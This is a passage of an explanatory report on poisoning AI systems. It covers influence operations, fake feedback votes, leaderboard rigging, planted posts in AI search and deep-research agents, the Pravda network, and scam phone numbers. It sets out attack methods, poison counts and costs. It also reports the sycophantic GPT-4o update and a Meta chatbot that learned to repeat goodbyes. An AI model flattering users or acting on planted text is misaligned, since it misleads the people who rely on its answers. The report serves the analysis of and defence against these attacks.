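| Iran, posing as Americans | 35 | None reported | About 79,000 |
| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | 38 | $21,400 | About 190,000 |
| Israel, for hire | 1,263 | $100 | About 280,000 |

The network with the smallest audience had some of the most elaborate personas, including AI-generated analysts who spoke to the camera. It promoted the International Burke Institute, which ranked countries by their "sovereignty". The French and Spanish network paid for patriotic adverts with no political message, gathered followers, and then began to show them political posts. The Iranian network ran meme accounts and tagged real journalists and politicians. Meta does not say how many of any network's followers were real.

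OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the operators of the Burke Institute campaign had ChatGPT write social media posts and comments in English and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. Most posts got few views, although the associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The institute's website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI considered this apparent credibility more important than the audience reached so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute disputed press coverage of the findings.

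Similarly, an earlier operation described by OpenAI (2025) used several AI tools and had moved into short videos, but its main X account had only 172 followers.

Attackers value older accounts. Meta removed about 575,000 nearly inactive Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan. It thinks somebody was storing them until they looked old enough to sell or use. Many had unpronounceable, computer-generated Hindi names. A network aimed at Hungary's election created some of its pages months in advance and filled them with genuine news. Attackers can also buy views directly. In the NATO test, adverts placed through bought accounts got 206,234 views for €130, but only 200 likes.

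AI could also make it cheaper to build trusted accounts with an established history, since a program can run a plausible persona for months before anyone needs it. The sceptics' case is weaker for poisoning than for persuasion, because an influence campaign needs readers, while a fake comment can raise the engagement that a recommender measures even if nobody reads it. How much the comment helps an attacker depends on whether the platform gives less weight to new accounts or accounts with few connections.

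### When one publisher is enough

Accounts matter even less to someone who wants to put text into pretraining data, because a publisher can fill a website without a platform's permission. Meta traced one network that promoted support for Ukraine's military to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria. The network ran news websites in several languages and published articles written by language models under the names of invented journalists. Its Instagram accounts had about 500 followers, so it failed as a social media campaign, but a small following doesn't keep a website out of a web crawl. Meta removed 88 accounts, which didn't affect the websites.

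The cost formula still works if *N* is the number of pages that must reach the training set, *p* is the cost of writing each page, *u* is the cost of hosting it, and *s* is the share of pages that the crawler collects and the filters keep. Language models help attackers more here than on social media because developers remove duplicates. Developers would probably discard most of the articles that the Burke Institute copied, but they could keep a newly written article on the same subject.

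Meta says it excludes content from known influence operations when it trains its models. That can't help with an operation nobody has discovered, and investigators may never notice a site that publishes flattering kettle reviews.

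## Can votes on a chatbot's answers change it for everyone?

Ordinary users' ratings have changed how deployed chatbots behave, but researchers have shown a deliberate attack only in the laboratory. There, 200 dishonest votes made a small model choose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of two-choice tests. Getting the model to repeat the falsehood in free-form answers was much harder. On a large service, an attacker would also have to get past sampling, filters and per-user limits, though having many accounts would help with the limits.

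### How a vote becomes training data

When a user rates an answer, the developer usually receives the conversation along with the vote. OpenAI receives the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years, may train on it, and removes the link to the user's account before using it. Removing the link protects privacy, but any check for one person voting hundreds of times has to happen first.

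Developers can use the votes to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts how much people will like an answer and so supplies one of the reward signals. They can also train the chatbot on the votes directly. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does this with single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. For each rated answer, it tries to reduce

loss = 1 − σ(*f*β[log(*p*/*p*₀) − *z*])

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives the answer, and *p*₀ is the probability that a copy frozen before this training gives it. *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the loss depends on changes in probability, and *z* measures how much the model differs overall from the copy. Training lowers the loss by making upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. Direct Preference Optimization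 (DPO) instead trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

### *LLM Hypnosis*

An attacker who can only write prompts and vote has to get the model to produce a false statement before they can upvote it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, did this by telling the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker then upvotes the false statement and downvotes the true one. Ordering the model to make the false statement would work less well, because the model would already be almost certain to make it and training could hardly make it more likely.

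The models mostly complied with the request. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and two open 7-billion-parameter models did so 47% and 68% of the time. The researchers trained one of the open models, Zephyr-7B, with KTO on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 (10%) were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers assembled the votes themselves and did not attack a live chatbot.

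They first measured what an attacker could do by inserting plain questions, false answers and upvotes straight into the data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of two-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. An ordinary user can't insert answers, and the results for one were lower:

| Planted behaviour | Two-choice questions | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that an invented animal exists | Rose from 5% to 51% or 65% | No clear effect |
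| Repeating false financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | No clear effect |
| Writing code that skips a security check | Reached 53% | 60% |

The team got the 65% figure for the animal by adding the question the attacker cared about to the end of each prompt. Random guessing scores 50% on a two-choice question, so at 51% the model was about as likely to answer as if the animal were real as to answer as if it were not. In open-ended answers, the model went back to what it had said before the attack, even when 40% of the data was poisoned. False statements appeared only when the team used 10,000 examples and poisoned half of them, and then in 16% of answers.

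The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in response to the kind of request that programmers actually make. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour a kind of answer it can already produce than to replace its existing knowledge with a new claim. They did not test product recommendations, but if the same is true there, the kettle maker has a better chance of success than someone promoting an invented animal, provided that the chatbot already mentions its kettle now and then.

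The attack barely affected the model's general ability. Its score on a short test of general knowledge was 63.2% before training, 62.9% after the direct insertion and about 60% after the ordinary user's attack.

The team also tried DPO with the same data. The model chose the falsehood in 11% of two-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. The paper describes this as comparable to KTO, but it is far below 51%, so there is only weak evidence that the attack works regardless of the training method.

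Earlier studies of poisoned preferences, such as *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) and *PoisonBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2024), typically assume that the attacker controls both the question and the answer, as Hillel and colleagues point out. A company that sells preference data could control both, unlike a person using a chatbot.

### Is one user enough?

*LLM Hypnosis* claims that a single user can change a model for everyone. One person could cast 200 votes, but few people could supply 10% of the feedback on a popular chatbot. The paper's best evidence against this objection is a test that mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the poisoned examples. As with poisoned documents in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share. But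 this was again a two-choice test, and 10,000 examples is a small dataset.

Real pipelines are larger. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on heart reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. The dataset had a million examples, 100,000 of which had received a heart. To control 10% of the dataset, an attacker would have needed 100,000 examples, as many as had received a heart.

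However, the rarity of ratings helps the attacker. Users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, so Meta raised the share of hearted messages to 10% of the training data to give the reward model enough examples to learn from. Each heart therefore counted about 100 times as much as its share of the traffic would suggest. Meta also filtered this data very little and kept hostile examples in it. It relied instead on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. The safety reward would counteract votes for dangerous answers, but not votes for a harmless product such as a kettle.

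*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later account of Meta's work, describes stronger protection in the training of the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The pipeline removes prompts that closely resemble one another, which would thin out hundreds of similar requests to pick a statement at random. Trained annotators provide the main reward. Meta decided that thumbs-up votes were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers for the training data. No single character can supply more than 3% of the conversations, but the main limits listed in the paper don't include one for individual users.

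Having many accounts would help an attacker get around a limit on votes per user. If an attack needs 100 poisoned examples and the developer keeps one in every 100 rated conversations, the attacker must cast about 10,000 votes. With no limit, one account could cast them all, though it would be conspicuous. If the developer counted at most five votes per account, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts, which would cost €280 at the 14 cents estimated earlier for a surviving Facebook account. Holding 10,000 plausible conversations would probably take more effort than buying the accounts.

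Other research suggests that 100 examples won't be enough for every aim. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model, but with an amount of poison that they thought might be impractical. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds data to a fixed set of preferences may need many poisoned examples to mislead the model. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), votes also affect the finished model less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do. These findings are compatible with *LLM Hypnosis* if the number of examples needed depends on the attacker's target. Rando and Tramèr wanted a backdoor that would defeat safety training, and other preference data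 works against that. Nothing in ordinary feedback contradicts a claim about an invented animal.

### Changes that nobody planned

The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known sign that ratings can change a deployed model even without an attacker. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, so the case does not show how much of the effect came from ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also believes thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

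OpenAI's checks before the release also relied partly on users' approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a launch. A slight preference for one kettle would be harder to notice than flattery, and a test for flattery would not detect it.

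Meta's experiment with hearts gives cleaner evidence, because Han and colleagues randomly assigned real users to versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version that ignored them. The share of its answers containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking.

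The reward model learned a pattern in the votes, and this led the chatbot to say goodbye more often, although nobody had asked for that. The kettle maker would need to create a similar pattern. If the chatbot named the company's kettle in 10,000 answers a month, about ten would normally receive a heart, so ten fake hearts would double the rate. Ten examples may well be too few to affect the reward model, but a rarely mentioned product needs far fewer fake votes than a popular one to stand out.

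### Votes on public leaderboards

People also vote on chatbots' answers at Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. These votes don't change the models, but a high ranking is valuable publicity.

To promote one model, an attacker has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple program could identify them with more than 95% accuracy based on which words they contained. The researchers then added fake votes to a private copy of the site's records, which held about 1.7 million real votes.

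| Change in position | Fake votes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The site picks models at random, so the model an attacker wants to promote seldom appears, and the attacker needs far more conversations than votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use the conversations in which it doesn't appear. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two rivals also slightly affects the models that have competed with them. With 20,000 votes, this method raised a model by about ten places, while voting only when the model appeared raised it by four. That test assumed the attacker knew which model wrote every answer. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

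With no defences, the first attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the model. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare a new one for each conversation, at about $2.20 each, and moving from fifth place to first would cost about $453,000. But Min and colleagues' program could identify models from prompts it had not seen, so a better program might avoid most of that cost.

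When the first study appeared in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it was adding logins. It said at the time that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the rankings.

The site can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. Attackers can avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever their own model is absent. The site could then publish slightly wrong scores to detect anyone who copies them, but this makes the leaderboard less accurate for everybody. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that strongly contradicted past results, which can be done even if the attacker uses many accounts, but their attack still raised the model's rank by at least six places.

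### Keeping bad votes out of training

The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* give a developer who trains on votes an easy clue to the attack, because they contain the statement that the user then approves. A filter could discard votes on any answer that the user dictated. It would not catch the kettle maker's helpers, who could ask normal shopping questions and vote only when an answer mentioned the right kettle.

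Finding the dishonest voters would help more. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), researchers used labels from the public to train a program to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. When half the people were trolls who mislabelled messages, the program was wrong 31% of the time. Removing all the trolls' labels reduced this to 8%, compared with 4% when everyone was honest. A real developer would do worse, because the test assumed perfect knowledge of who the trolls were. Intent is also hard to judge from a vote. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules.

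*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for sudden changes, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings for one product from a single region. In its hypothetical example, a network of hijacked computers trains a travel assistant to prefer a fraudulent company. An attacker with enough accounts could avoid such a jump by spreading the votes over several regions and months.

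When a company retrains its model often, attackers have less need to work slowly and the company has less time for checks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns users' interactions into rewards for training its model and can produce a new version every five hours.

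## Can planted posts change the answers of AI search?

Planted posts can change the answers of AI search, most easily when few other pages cover the subject. In a live test, eight of ten AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week of researchers posting about it on public websites. In a simulation, 13 words added to one page put a made-up product or service into 22% to 37% of the reports that research agents wrote. Scammers, marketers, activists and propagandists have also tried this, with some visible successes. When the cause of a success is clear, the AI system read the planted page while answering. Nobody has shown that any of these campaigns changed a model through its training data.

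### How a question becomes an answer

In an AI search tool, a language model usually rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries. A search engine returns pages for each query, and a ranking program keeps the pages that look most relevant and credible. The language model then writes an answer from selected passages and links to some of them. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* that users see this answer first, whereas an ordinary search engine gives them a list of links to compare for themselves.

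A deep-research agent repeats this cycle many times. It splits the question into parts, searches for each, uses the results to plan more searches, and finally writes a long report with citations. One bad page can still matter despite the number of searches, because differently worded searches on the same subject often return the same pages. Someone who asks for the best kettle for hard water and someone who asks which kettles last longest may both get an answer based on the same Reddit thread, since few other pages contain so many people's experiences with kettles.

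Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how often AI research agents retrieve user-generated pages. They gave three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and how to cancel an internet contract. All three searched Google through the same service and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Pages on eight sites that publish user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of the links the agents retrieved. More than half of those pages were on Reddit.

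For an attacker, the useful pages are those that keep coming up. The researchers define a page's recurrence as the share of a topic's questions for which the agent retrieves it:

recurrence = (questions that retrieve the page) / (all questions on the topic)

OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, a recurrence of 1. In at least ten of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. Weight-loss supplements had almost no recurring user-generated pages, probably because health authorities' websites fill the results.

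Commercial tools also rely heavily on a few sites. Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations from ten tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and six Chinese services. Each tool's 20 most-cited sites accounted for between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. But two tools' top-20 lists shared only six or seven sites on average, so an attacker has to choose where to post for each tool.

Many of these sites are easy to post on. The team tested 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited sites and found that 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. On 18 of the 22, posts appeared within minutes or without visible review.

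### Thirteen words on one page

Zhang and colleagues simulated the attack without changing anything on the real web. For each agent and topic, they picked the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often. They wrote a recommendation of about 13 words for a fictional product or service. Whenever the agent's search returned the chosen page, their software added the recommendation to the text that the agent received.

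Reddit blocks simple automated requests, so the agents usually saw only the search engine's snippet of each page. A snippet is an extract of about 25 words, so thirteen words were a large part of what the agents could see.

The attack has to clear two hurdles. The search must return the altered page, and the agent must then use the planted words:

P(named) = P(page returned) × P(named, given that the page was returned)

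| Agent | Altered page returned | Item named when the page was returned | Item named in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of generated reports cite the planted content. In the detailed results, those figures are the share of reports that named the fictional item when the search had returned the altered page. Across all reports, 22% to 37% named it. More reports cited the altered page (34% to 61%), but naming the item is the better test of whether the attack worked, because a report can cite a Reddit thread for something a real user wrote.

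The agents' designs explain some of the differences between them. Co-STORM put every snippet it received into its notes, so it cited the altered page whenever the search returned it. OmniThink kept only the three passages most similar to the section it was writing, which screened out some of the planted text. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the share of all reports that named the item to between 33% and 46%.

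Answers were much easier to influence on some subjects than on others. When the search returned the altered page, STORM named a fictional roadside-assistance company every time but never named a fictional cryptocurrency. Under the same condition, the agents named the fictional product in 20% to 60% of reports on questions asking for the best antivirus software. On questions comparing two named vacuum cleaners, Co-STORM named the fictional product in 14% of reports and STORM in 18%. This difference matters to the kettle maker because a shopper who asks for the best kettle leaves more room for an unfamiliar brand than one who asks which of two kettles is better.

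The results for a single topic are rough, because most topics had only 11 questions. For example, on cancelling an internet contract, Co-STORM named the fictional service in 41% of reports in the main test and 72% in another test with a message of about the same length. The second test also compared message lengths. Eight-word messages led to mentions in 15% to 43% of reports, depending on the agent, while messages of about 21 words led to mentions in all of Co-STORM's reports and 89% of STORM's.

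### How realistic was the simulation?

The snippet test assumes that the search engine would choose the attacker's words for its 25-word extract, which someone posting a comment cannot control. The researchers therefore also gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically around 1,000 words long, with about 130 words of promotion added to the end of three of them. The planted text now made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. The agents still named the promoted item in 30% to 53% of reports when the search returned an altered thread, and in 18% to 31% of all reports.

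This is stronger evidence than the snippet test, because the planted words appeared alongside a full discussion. The end of a thread is also a poor position for an attacker, because some agents cut off long pages. Fake up-votes could move the comment nearer the top.

Other assumptions favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues chose their target pages from records of the agents' searches. An attacker could get the same records by running the open-source agents but would have to guess what a commercial one retrieves. The simulation also left out moderators, who might delete the comment before a search engine found it, and the researchers did not test how long a page keeps its place in the results. Newer models might give unsupported praise less weight than GPT-4o-mini did, but the researchers didn't test any this way.

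### A supplement that doesn't exist

The team later tried the attack on a subject where bad advice could cause physical harm. They adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take particular supplements, peptides or similar compounds, most of which US regulators have not approved. They gave the questions to Co-STORM and added praise for a nonexistent compound to its search snippets.

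The search returned altered text for 99 questions (21.5%). The compound was named in 46 reports, which is 10% of all reports and 46.5% of those where the agent saw the altered text. The 46.5% is close to the 50.6% for Co-STORM in the main experiment. The attack reached fewer reports mainly because the questions were more varied, so the same pages came up less often.

The paper describes the 10% as recommendations, but the researchers counted any report that contained the compound's name. In their published example, the report said some users had switched to the compound and got better results. That is weaker than a recommendation, though it could easily prompt a reader to look for the compound.

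### Live tests on commercial tools

Zhang's team could not run the attack on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research because those agents search from the companies' own servers. Testing them would have required publishing false material on the real web, which the researchers considered unethical, so they compared the agents' citations instead. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations (623 of 5,157) but only 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). Gemini therefore looks more exposed, although agents may read pages they don't cite.

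Liu and colleagues opened ordinary accounts on live websites that AI search tools already cited, and posted about a concept they had invented, without using fake votes. Each post included distinctive names, phrases or numbers so that they could recognise the material in an answer. Eight of the ten tools cited the posts within seven days, the fastest in 24 hours and the slowest in more than five days. In the most successful combination of tool and topic, the distinctive details appeared in 65.7% of later answers.

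The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. On five matched pairs of topics with little competition, posts on frequently cited sites appeared in answers sooner than posts on rarely cited ones. The best result from a rarely cited site came only after 20 posts. A WordPress site that the team hosted itself had not been cited after a week and 40 posts. The kettle maker might therefore get more from one post on a frequently cited public platform than from dozens on its own website.

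The invented concept was an easy case because no other page on the web mentioned it, whereas a new claim about kettles would have to compete with thousands of existing reviews. Southern (2026) notes in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four tools for the English-language web cited the concept, but the team's other topics mostly weren't cited. Liu's team also say they have not shown that they can reliably manipulate arbitrary answers or recommendations.

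The team also bought the attack as a service, paying $14 to a company that sells "generative engine optimisation" (GEO), the practice of getting clients into AI-written answers. The company published 13 posts on five platforms in 28 minutes. Within an hour, one AI search tool cited a post and repeated its distinctive details, which had not appeared in any of the team's searches before the purchase. The team made only one purchase, for a fabricated research topic, so the test shows that such a service can work but not how often. In all these live tests, the tools cited posts that were at most a few days old, which is clear evidence that they retrieved them.

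### Marketing disguised as conversation

Reddit is one of the sources that chatbots cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), so it is an obvious place for companies to plant posts. In May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators accused companies of secretly posting there to influence chatbots' answers.

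The moderators' account is good evidence that companies were trying to change AI answers, since the posts had become common enough for the moderators to close a popular subject to everyone. The moderators describe an attempt at retrieval poisoning, because they blame AI search engines that draw answers from Reddit. But they did not measure whether any chatbot's answer changed, so the case does not show an effect through either retrieval or training.

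Reddit uses AI to look for coordinated fake activity. It has cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and removes nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). Neither figure measures how much disguised marketing remains. A single well-written comment from a real customer's account would look like the activity Reddit wants.

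### The Pravda network

The best-known political case is a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network, or Portal Kombat. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper by the developers of a multilingual language model. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

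Two audits in 2025 reached very different results. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, conducted one. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published the other, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | On 15 false claims that the network had spread | 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims, some taken from NewsGuard |
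| Chatbots | Ten leading chatbots | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, tested from Manchester and Bern |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Use of the network as a source | Seven of the ten chatbots cited it | 8% of answers referred to it, mostly to debunk it |

(The details of NewsGuard's audit come from Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* and The Daily Declaration (2025), and the later study's percentages from UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney.)

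The citation figures measure different things. NewsGuard's "seven of ten" is the number of chatbots that cited the network at least once. The 8% is a share of answers, including those that mentioned a Pravda site to correct it. The scores for repeating falsehoods are more comparable, so the gap between 33% and 5% needs another explanation.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard drew all of its questions from claims the network had promoted, which is a reasonable way to test whether chatbots can be fooled. According to Pulse-Z, Alyukov's team objects that a result like NewsGuard's depends on asking specific questions about obscure subjects, where credible outlets have published little and the chatbot has no safeguard against dubious sites. The team calls this lack of reliable coverage a data void. In its own tests, references to Pravda sites appeared mostly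 in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered.

With only 13 prompts, though, a single prompt could account for almost the whole 8%. If the team asked each prompt equally often, one that led every chatbot to a Pravda site would produce 7.7% by itself. A slightly different set of prompts could have doubled the result or reduced it to nearly zero.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues' appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025) lists no references to the network for NewsGuard's question about whether Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. When the UTS article's author tried that question and another of NewsGuard's, ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard's audit had drawn attention to these claims months earlier, so reliable pages may have covered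 them by the time others repeated the questions.

The audits covered different sets of chatbots, and the chatbots changed over the same period. In another appendix, *Model comparison* (2025), Alyukov's team compared ChatGPT-4o with a smaller version, and Grok-2 with Grok-3. OpenAI and xAI have since released several newer models, so neither audit reliably shows how often chatbots repeat the network's claims in late 2026. The audits also did not measure how often ordinary users see such claims, because both used only questions about Russian narratives.

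Alyukov and colleagues conclude that these references reflect gaps in information, not manipulation. But a gap only explains when a chatbot will use a bad source, and someone still has to publish that source. Lawfare argues that accidental exposure and deliberate seeding both contribute. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps whether or not its operators know where they are. The Harvard study can still help in choosing a remedy, since accurate reporting on a neglected subject could do more good than a general warning about Russian propaganda.

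The citations show that chatbots retrieved the network's pages. When a chatbot repeated a claim without a citation, neither audit determined whether the claim came from retrieval or training. Techdirt argues that the network publishes so many articles that Russian narratives will end up in training sets. That is plausible, and TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their training data as a precaution. Showing that training on the articles changed a chatbot's answers would require turning off web search and comparing the answers with those of a similar model trained without the articles.

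There is even less evidence that a more recent operation had an effect. In 2026, a website posing as an American think tank published more than half a million words in nine days, as part of an effort to get chatbots to give pro-Israel arguments. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* cites reports that the advertising firm behind it received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The article warns that such material becomes part of models' training data, but gives no evidence that any model learned from the site or that any chatbot cited it.

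### False customer-service numbers

Scammers have the simpler aim of getting a chatbot to give out their phone number when someone asks how to reach an airline or a bank. In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers reported active campaigns against 374 well-known brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the scammers publish thousands of posts a day on social media and on government and university websites, each containing a false support number. Customers who call reach a professional-sounding call centre that offers to help with a cancellation or booking but charges far more than the official rate.

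Removing the posts doesn't always help, because archived copies can keep supplying the number. Gizmodo describes a separate report by the security company Aurascape, which found scammers' numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results.

These cases suggest that the false numbers come from retrieval, since the scammers keep publishing new posts and the affected products answer from search results. The researchers documented scam numbers in chatbots' answers, but 374 is how many brands scammers targeted, not how many had a false number in a chatbot's answer. Globes doesn't report how often chatbots gave false numbers.

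Google and OpenAI could have supplied such a rate, but both treated the matter as outside their security programmes. Google told the researchers that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its scheme that pays people to report security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", because a chatbot's answers vary between queries.

That variation is a weak reason to dismiss the problem. Results also varied in Zhang's simulations, since an agent might retrieve the altered page on one run and miss it on the next. If 10,000 people asked for an airline's number and 2% of the answers gave the scammers' number, 200 people would receive it. Yet someone who repeated the question ten times would have about an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.98¹⁰).

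### The r/poison forum

Some people plant falsehoods to make AI systems worse. The Reddit forum r/poison, which Reddit calls r/poisonai in its statement, began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the wider movement's aim as feeding future models so much bad information that people stop finding them useful. That would require changing what the models learn in training.

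The movement's clearest known success was in AI search. In June 2026, its members posted an absurd story in which Donald Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. For a time, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead got an AI summary stating that he had died of rabies on 7 June. The error seems to have disappeared by August.

The error almost certainly came from retrieval, because the summary repeated a date and cause of death that the posters had only just invented, and the error went away without any sign that DuckDuckGo had retrained a model. The case also shows that a data void can exist within a heavily covered subject. Millions of pages discuss Trump, but before the hoax no news outlet had a reason to report that he had not died of rabies.

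There is no public evidence that the forum has made a later model worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that some text from anti-AI poisoning tools has entered public web crawls, but entering a crawl is only the first step towards changing a model. Developers may also find a popular joke easier to filter out than a falsehood spread quietly, because the people behind it discuss it in public. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because its content was clearly satire. A human reader would probably agree, but DuckDuckGo's summary presented the joke as fact.

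### Keeping planted text out of answers

The simplest defence is to stop AI search tools from reading user-generated sites. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blocking eight such sites in Co-STORM, which would have prevented their attack. The agent did not search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. An automated grader's score for the reports dropped slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

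The researchers still conclude that blocking makes reports worse. They argue that the grader mostly rewards good writing and may not notice the loss of first-hand experience. That concern is reasonable for questions about brunch or the reliability of kettles, but their measurements don't establish it. At least one commercial product, OpenAI's agent, seems to work adequately while citing hardly any user-generated pages. Blocking also wouldn't stop the false support phone numbers that scammers post on government and university websites.

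A tool could instead inspect each passage and discard the suspicious ones. Zhang's team tried filters based on perplexity, which can catch the garbled text that some older attacks produce. But the planted text in this study was slightly more fluent than real comments, so a filter that removed odd-looking text would have discarded real comments first. Even if the filter looked for unusually fluent text, the best of three methods, given one planted and one real snippet at random, would pick out the planted one only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

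Asking a language model to judge each passage might work better. The team calculated that checking only user-generated pages would increase an agent's model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. They did not test how accurately the model would spot planted text. This would be difficult because a satisfied customer and a paid promoter may write the same sentence about a product.

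The team also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports by comparing each poisoned report with a clean one on the same question. They found the pair more alike than clean reports on different questions within the same topic. This is a weak test, because reports on different questions ought to differ. A comparison with two clean reports on the same question would be fairer, but the method would still be impractical because an AI search company doesn't have a known clean report to compare with each answer.

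Another option is for the search tool to repeat a claim only if several sources support it. This would stop a lone Reddit comment, and it would have kept Zhang's fictional restaurant and dating app out of most reports. It would do less against someone who can post in many places. The scammers' phone numbers already seem to have several sources, and the $14 purchase produced 13 posts on five platforms. The check works only if the tool can detect whether different people wrote the posts. For phone numbers, it would be easier for the tool to use the company's own website.

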